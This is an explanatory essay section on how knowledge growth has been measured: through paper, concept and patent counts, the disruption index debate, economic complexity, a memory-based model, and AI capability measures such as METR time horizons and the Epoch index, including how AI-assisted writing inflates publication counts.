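The welfare measures are clearly better for judging how people are doing now, because they don't assume that knowledge will reach people and do them good. They are weaker as a guide to the future. The UN expert group partly recognises this by including produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital in its dashboard, on the grounds that they sustain well-being over time. That reason applies at least as well to knowledge, which has probably done more than any of them to lengthen lives since the late nineteenth century. The group says it left out research because it wanted only outcomes,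 but a stock of machines and buildings isn't an outcome in people's lives either. A stronger reason for leaving knowledge out would be that nobody can measure it well enough.

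## Counting knowledge directly

People have tried to measure knowledge for more than seventy years, mostly by counting the documents that contain it. Papers and patents are easy to count, and each is supposed to contain something new. Later measures use the words in those documents, the citations between them, or the goods that countries know how to make.

### Papers

In 1951 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Starting from a single paper in 1760, the total doubled every 11.8 years, which implies about 1,150 papers by 1880. After 1880, mathematicians added a fairly steady number each year. Science as a whole did not slow down similarly. According to Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price reported in 1963 that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century.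 Price knew this growth could not last, because no society can keep finding more scientists and more money to pay them.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, did not find the expected levelling off in four large publication databases. An exponential curve fitted the total number of publications up to 2018 better than one that flattens out. Since the seventeenth century, the total has grown by an average of 4.10 per cent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Since 1952, it has grown by 5.08 per cent a year, doubling every 14 years.

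At that rate, there were about 26 times as many publications in 2018 as in 1952, but hardly anyone would say that people knew 26 times as much. A paper that corrects a misprint may count the same as one that explains a disease. Bornmann and colleagues write that it is unclear whether more publications mean more usable knowledge. They also cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who found that individual scientists have mostly not been publishing more, after allowing for co-authors. The growth has come mainly from having more scientists, so the number of papers largely reflects the number of researchers, which is a measure of effort.

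British publications grew by 4.97 per cent a year over more than two centuries, while British GDP grew by only 3.05 per cent, even before adjusting for inflation. The gap could mean that knowledge grew faster than GDP, or that the average paper came to add less knowledge.

### Concepts

Counting concepts instead of papers should remove some of the repetition. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) split the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine into short phrases. Each phrase counted as a concept, so "mass-energy equivalence" was different from "mass" or "energy". Milojević then counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases, roughly the number in 3,000 titles. Over periods of 60 to 130 years, the number of articles published each year rose a hundred- to a thousand-fold, but the number of different phrases in a sample rose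 only a few-fold.

Variety did not always rise and fall with the number of papers. During the Second World War, the number of physics papers fell by four-fifths, but their titles stayed as varied as before. In the 1970s, the number of papers stagnated while variety grew at its fastest. Articles by very large teams were much more alike than articles by individuals or small groups. In physics, the work of teams with more than 100 authors covered only 35 per cent as many concepts as the same amount of work by the most varied groups.

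The contrast between papers and concepts is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems. A sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. If 4,000 were different at the start, the count could rise at most 2.5 times, however much scientists discovered, while the number of papers has no such limit. Milojević's count also measures how varied a field's work is at a given time, not how many concepts the field has accumulated. If physicists had dropped every topic of 1950 by the year 2000 and taken up an equal number of new ones, the count would be the same in both years, although physicists would have learned a great deal.

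The choice of journals matters too. Variety in physics hardly changed in the first decades of the twentieth century, when physicists were developing relativity and quantum mechanics. Milojević explains that the data came from American journals, while most of the founders of modern physics were publishing in Europe.

*Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) reports a similar pattern in computational linguistics, where the number of papers grew exponentially and the variety of terms grew more slowly. It proposes giving extra weight to terms that are new or especially informative. This would help separate new topics from old ones, but it could also give extra weight to old ideas that researchers have renamed.

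### Patents

Patents describe inventions in detail, and the American records go back almost two centuries. A simple count gives the telephone and an improved lamp cover the same weight, so economists often weight patents by how many later ones cite them. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) compares the wording of patents instead, partly because American patents did not cite earlier ones consistently until 1947. Citations can also be strange. In 2002 a five-year-old received a patent for a method of swinging on a swing, and later patents on DNA-binding proteins cite it.

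The idea is that an important invention is unlike what came before it and like what came after. For each patent, Kelly and colleagues added up its similarity to later patents and divided by its similarity to those of the previous five years:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Suppose its similarity to earlier patents adds up to 10 and its similarity to later ones to 40. Its score is then 40 divided by 10, or 4. A car company's 1990 patent for an alternating-current ignition system might resemble many earlier and later patents, with a total of 40 for each group, and so score 1. To stop common words from dominating the comparison, the researchers gave less weight to words that were already widespread when the earlier patent of a pair appeared.

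Kelly and colleagues applied their index to about nine million patents from 1840 to 2010 and called the top tenth breakthroughs. These came in three waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. In a 2018 version of the paper, they also found that the index strongly predicts productivity, so it seems to pick up ideas that people went on to use.

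They tested the scores on about 250 famous patents. On average these ranked above 74 per cent of all patents, which is good but far from perfect. Pasteurisation and Morse code came in the bottom fifth. Changes in what people choose to patent can also distort the scores. When software companies began to file large numbers of patents, the early ones looked important because many similar ones followed.

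A more basic limit is that patents cover only inventions, which leaves out much knowledge. Nobody can patent the fact that the gut absorbs salt along with glucose, or the formula that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The method also needs later patents for comparison, so nobody can use it in 2026 to measure how important that year's inventions are.

### Disruption

The disruption index uses citations to ask whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it, much like Kuhn's distinction between replacing a framework and solving puzzles within one. It sorts later papers by what they cite. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

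disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Two imaginary papers show how it works.

| Later papers that cite | Paper X | Paper Y |
|---|---|---|
| The paper only (F) | 6 | 2 |
| The paper and its references (B) | 2 | 6 |
| Its references only (R) | 2 | 2 |
| Disruption | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Most people who used X no longer needed the work behind it, but most people who used Y still needed the work behind Y as well. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) gives two real examples, counting citations over five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, and a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating how electrons behave scores −0.22.

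"Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time" calculated the disruption index for about 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, average disruption fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980. *Nature* published a version in 2023, and politicians and newspapers took it as evidence that science was slowing down.

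A less famous result in the same study is that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers one year and 10,000 fifty years later, and ten are highly disruptive each time. The share has fallen by 90 per cent, but scientists are still adding ten breakthroughs a year. That would be steady progress, though it would take many more researchers, which fits what Bloom and colleagues found about research productivity.

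Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that the decline came from faulty records. If a database has lost a paper's references, B and R are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Paper Y would jump from −0.4 to 1. The original data contained 972,161 papers that scored exactly 1, but a software bug had left them out of a chart. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with no recorded references against another database and found that 93 did have references. As record-keeping improved, such errors became rarer, and average disruption fell. When the team removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared, while the decline for patents shrank.

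In reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, pointed out that the other database was worse than theirs. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database they had used, which had recorded the references correctly for 45. About a fifth of the critics' sample consisted of items that were not research, such as obituaries, editorials and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. When they applied the critics' statistical correction to their original data, disruption still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compared this fall with the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize.

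Nature published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, claiming that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB, said the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking, while INSEAD, where Park works, announced that the team had refuted the criticism. Both sides have a point, because the corrected fall of 0.082 is statistically solid but less than a quarter of the fall in the original averages for the physical sciences.

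Longer reference lists may explain some of the rest. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls automatically as scientists publish more papers. If 32 later papers cite only X's references, instead of 2, X's score drops from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the papers that cite X haven't changed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Petersen and colleagues' corrected figures suggest that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues reply that the index still declines when they leave R out of the formula.

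The best support for a real decline comes from measures that don't use citations. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of these compare the text of patents, the features of cars and mobile phones, or recordings of Brazilian dance music. Exceptions include AI research after 2014. The five compilers did not grade the studies by quality, and three of them also wrote the original study. Still, one database error could hardly explain the declines found in these other kinds of data.

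Even so, it isn't clear what the index measures. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) sets two standards for such an index and reports that none of the well-known versions it tests meets both. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that nobody can identify a breakthrough from citation patterns without considering what the paper says. The two real examples support that argument. Kohn won a Nobel prize for the work that scores −0.22, and chemists and physicists use the method constantly. The work added a great deal to knowledge without making earlier work obsolete, so even a perfect measure of disruption would be a poor measure of how much people learn.

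### What countries can make

Much practical knowledge never appears in a paper or patent. In 2009 the physicist César Hidalgo and the economist Ricardo Hausmann proposed inferring it from trade, reasoning that people can export a product successfully only if they know how to make it. They count a country as an exporter of, say, shirts if shirts make up at least as large a share of its exports as of world trade.

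The table shows four imaginary countries, with a 1 for each product they export.

| | Coffee | Shirts | Engines | Scanners | Diamonds | Products exported | Average number of exporters of those products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Belmar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Corva | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Delan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

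Arden and Belmar export the same number of products, but Arden's are rarer, which suggests that its people know how to do more difficult things. However, rarity is not always a sign of knowledge. Delan's exports are as rare as Arden's on average because they include diamonds, which few countries have in the ground.

To deal with this, Hidalgo and Hausmann look at what else the exporters of each product can make. The only exporter of scanners exports three products, and the only exporter of diamonds exports two. Repeating this for every product and averaging over each country's exports gives 2.89 for Arden, 2.67 for Belmar, 2.50 for Corva and 2.17 for Delan, which drops to last place. The economic complexity index continues averaging back and forth between products and countries until the ranking stops changing, then rescales the scores so that the average country scores zero.

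Hidalgo and Hausmann found that countries with a high index tend to be rich, and that those with a higher index than their income would suggest tended to grow faster afterwards. The index therefore seems to contain information about future growth that GDP lacks. It is also one of the few measures here that include unwritten know-how.

The Economic Complexity Index can also be badly wrong about particular countries. Harvard's Growth Lab, which publishes a version, has placed Australia outside the top 80 because it exports a lot of iron ore and coal. Australians also know how to run hospitals and universities, but trade figures for goods don't reflect that. A country that assembles phones from imported chips, meanwhile, may get credit for knowledge that people in other countries have. In 2019 Penny Mealy, Doyne Farmer and Alexander Teytelboym showed that the calculation is mathematically equivalent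 to a method for sorting countries into groups with similar exports. A high score means that a country exports the same kinds of things as other high-scoring countries, and it is a further assumption that those things need more know-how.

The rescaling is a bigger obstacle to measuring human progress. Since the average is always zero, the index would not rise if people in every country learned to make far more than before. It is useful for comparing countries at one time. A country can also climb the ranking by copying, as South Korea did, so the index tracks where know-how has spread rather than whether anyone has discovered anything.

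### Knowledge as memory

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, proposes a single unit for all knowledge. If everything a civilisation has verified were stored in a database, with links between related items, the amount of knowledge would be the memory space the items take up. Random files would not count, because nobody has verified that they are true of anything.

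In the model built on this idea, existing knowledge helps people to produce more, so growth speeds up until shortages of energy and other resources hold it back. If v is the amount of new knowledge a year, then

dv/dt = av²(1 − bv) − cv

Here *a* sets how strongly existing knowledge drives the growth of new knowledge, *b* how soon resources run short, and *c* how fast people lose knowledge or stop using it. Including losses improves on counting papers, since that count never goes down.

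But the amount of memory knowledge takes up doesn't measure its value. The verified weights of a million grains of sand, at four bytes each, take up 4 million bytes, while the formula that disproved the Jacobian conjecture fits into fewer than 100. Measured by memory, the sand data is worth at least 40,000 times as much. A good explanation can even reduce the memory needed to store knowledge. An astronomer who understands gravity can replace long tables of planetary positions with a few equations and some starting values. If the astronomer then deletes the tables, measured knowledge falls, even though the equations give every position in the tables and many others.

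Nobody has built the database, either. Dolgonosov applies the model to yearly counts of international patent applications, which levelled off at about 0.3 million around 2020. Dolgonosov expects AI to make the counts rise again, and they may well, but that would show only that people were filing more applications.

### When writing a paper no longer requires understanding it

The one merit of counting papers used to be that writing one took effort and usually some understanding. AI has made this less true. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. At the rate publications have grown since 1952, that doubling would have taken about 14 years.

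In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It therefore introduced experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The video is sensible because it tests for understanding, which a paper used to indicate. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in November that a group of theorists wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

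AI systems proved important theorems in 2026, and some of the extra 865 or so submissions may contain more. But theorists did not learn twice as much as the year before. A 2027 submission count doesn't mean the same thing as a 2025 count, and no fixed correction will make them comparable while the tools keep changing.

In medicine, some of the additional papers are wrong. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) describe a very sharp rise over three years in manuscripts that analyse publicly available health data, many of which report misleading or biologically implausible findings. Each misleading paper still adds to the count, even though a reader who believed it would know less than before.

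The subtler measures are vulnerable too. A language model can vary the wording of titles, which would raise a count of concepts, or make a patent sound unlike its predecessors. If models write longer reference lists, average disruption scores will fall again for a reason unrelated to how disruptive the research is. Researchers can cause these distortions without cheating, just by letting a model do the writing.

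### Measuring what AI can do

Another option is to measure the AI systems themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

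where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. A horizon of four hours does not mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes.

In March 2025 METR reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 its estimates for the best models were above ten hours, but the margins of error were very wide because METR had few tasks that long. Companies have released stronger models since. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the horizon may be much shorter for other kinds of work.

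The research group Epoch AI instead combines the results of dozens of tests into its Capabilities Index. Not every model takes every test, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in 2025. The 20-point gap doesn't mean GPT-5 is about 15 per cent more capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. But the index can show whether progress is speeding up. In late 2025 Epoch found that the top score had risen nearly twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before.

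These are good measures of how fast one technology is improving, as lumens per watt would be for lamps, but they don't measure what people have learned by using it. Test-makers usually need to know the answers to mark the test, so a model that solves every problem may add nothing to what people know.

OpenAI's figures are closer to actual research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

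The percentage depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It could fall while the agents improve if researchers start giving them harder tasks, or rise without any improvement if they get more routine work. Monitoring a training run is also useful work that may teach nobody anything. An agent could complete every task in a project whose main idea turns out to be wrong, or repeat what another laboratory found a month earlier.

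On Deutsch's broad definition, a more capable model contains more knowledge, and time horizons might be a rough guide to part of what he calls wealth. But people can't criticise or build on knowledge inside a model until somebody extracts it in a form they can understand. METR's and Epoch's tests don't show whether anyone has done that.
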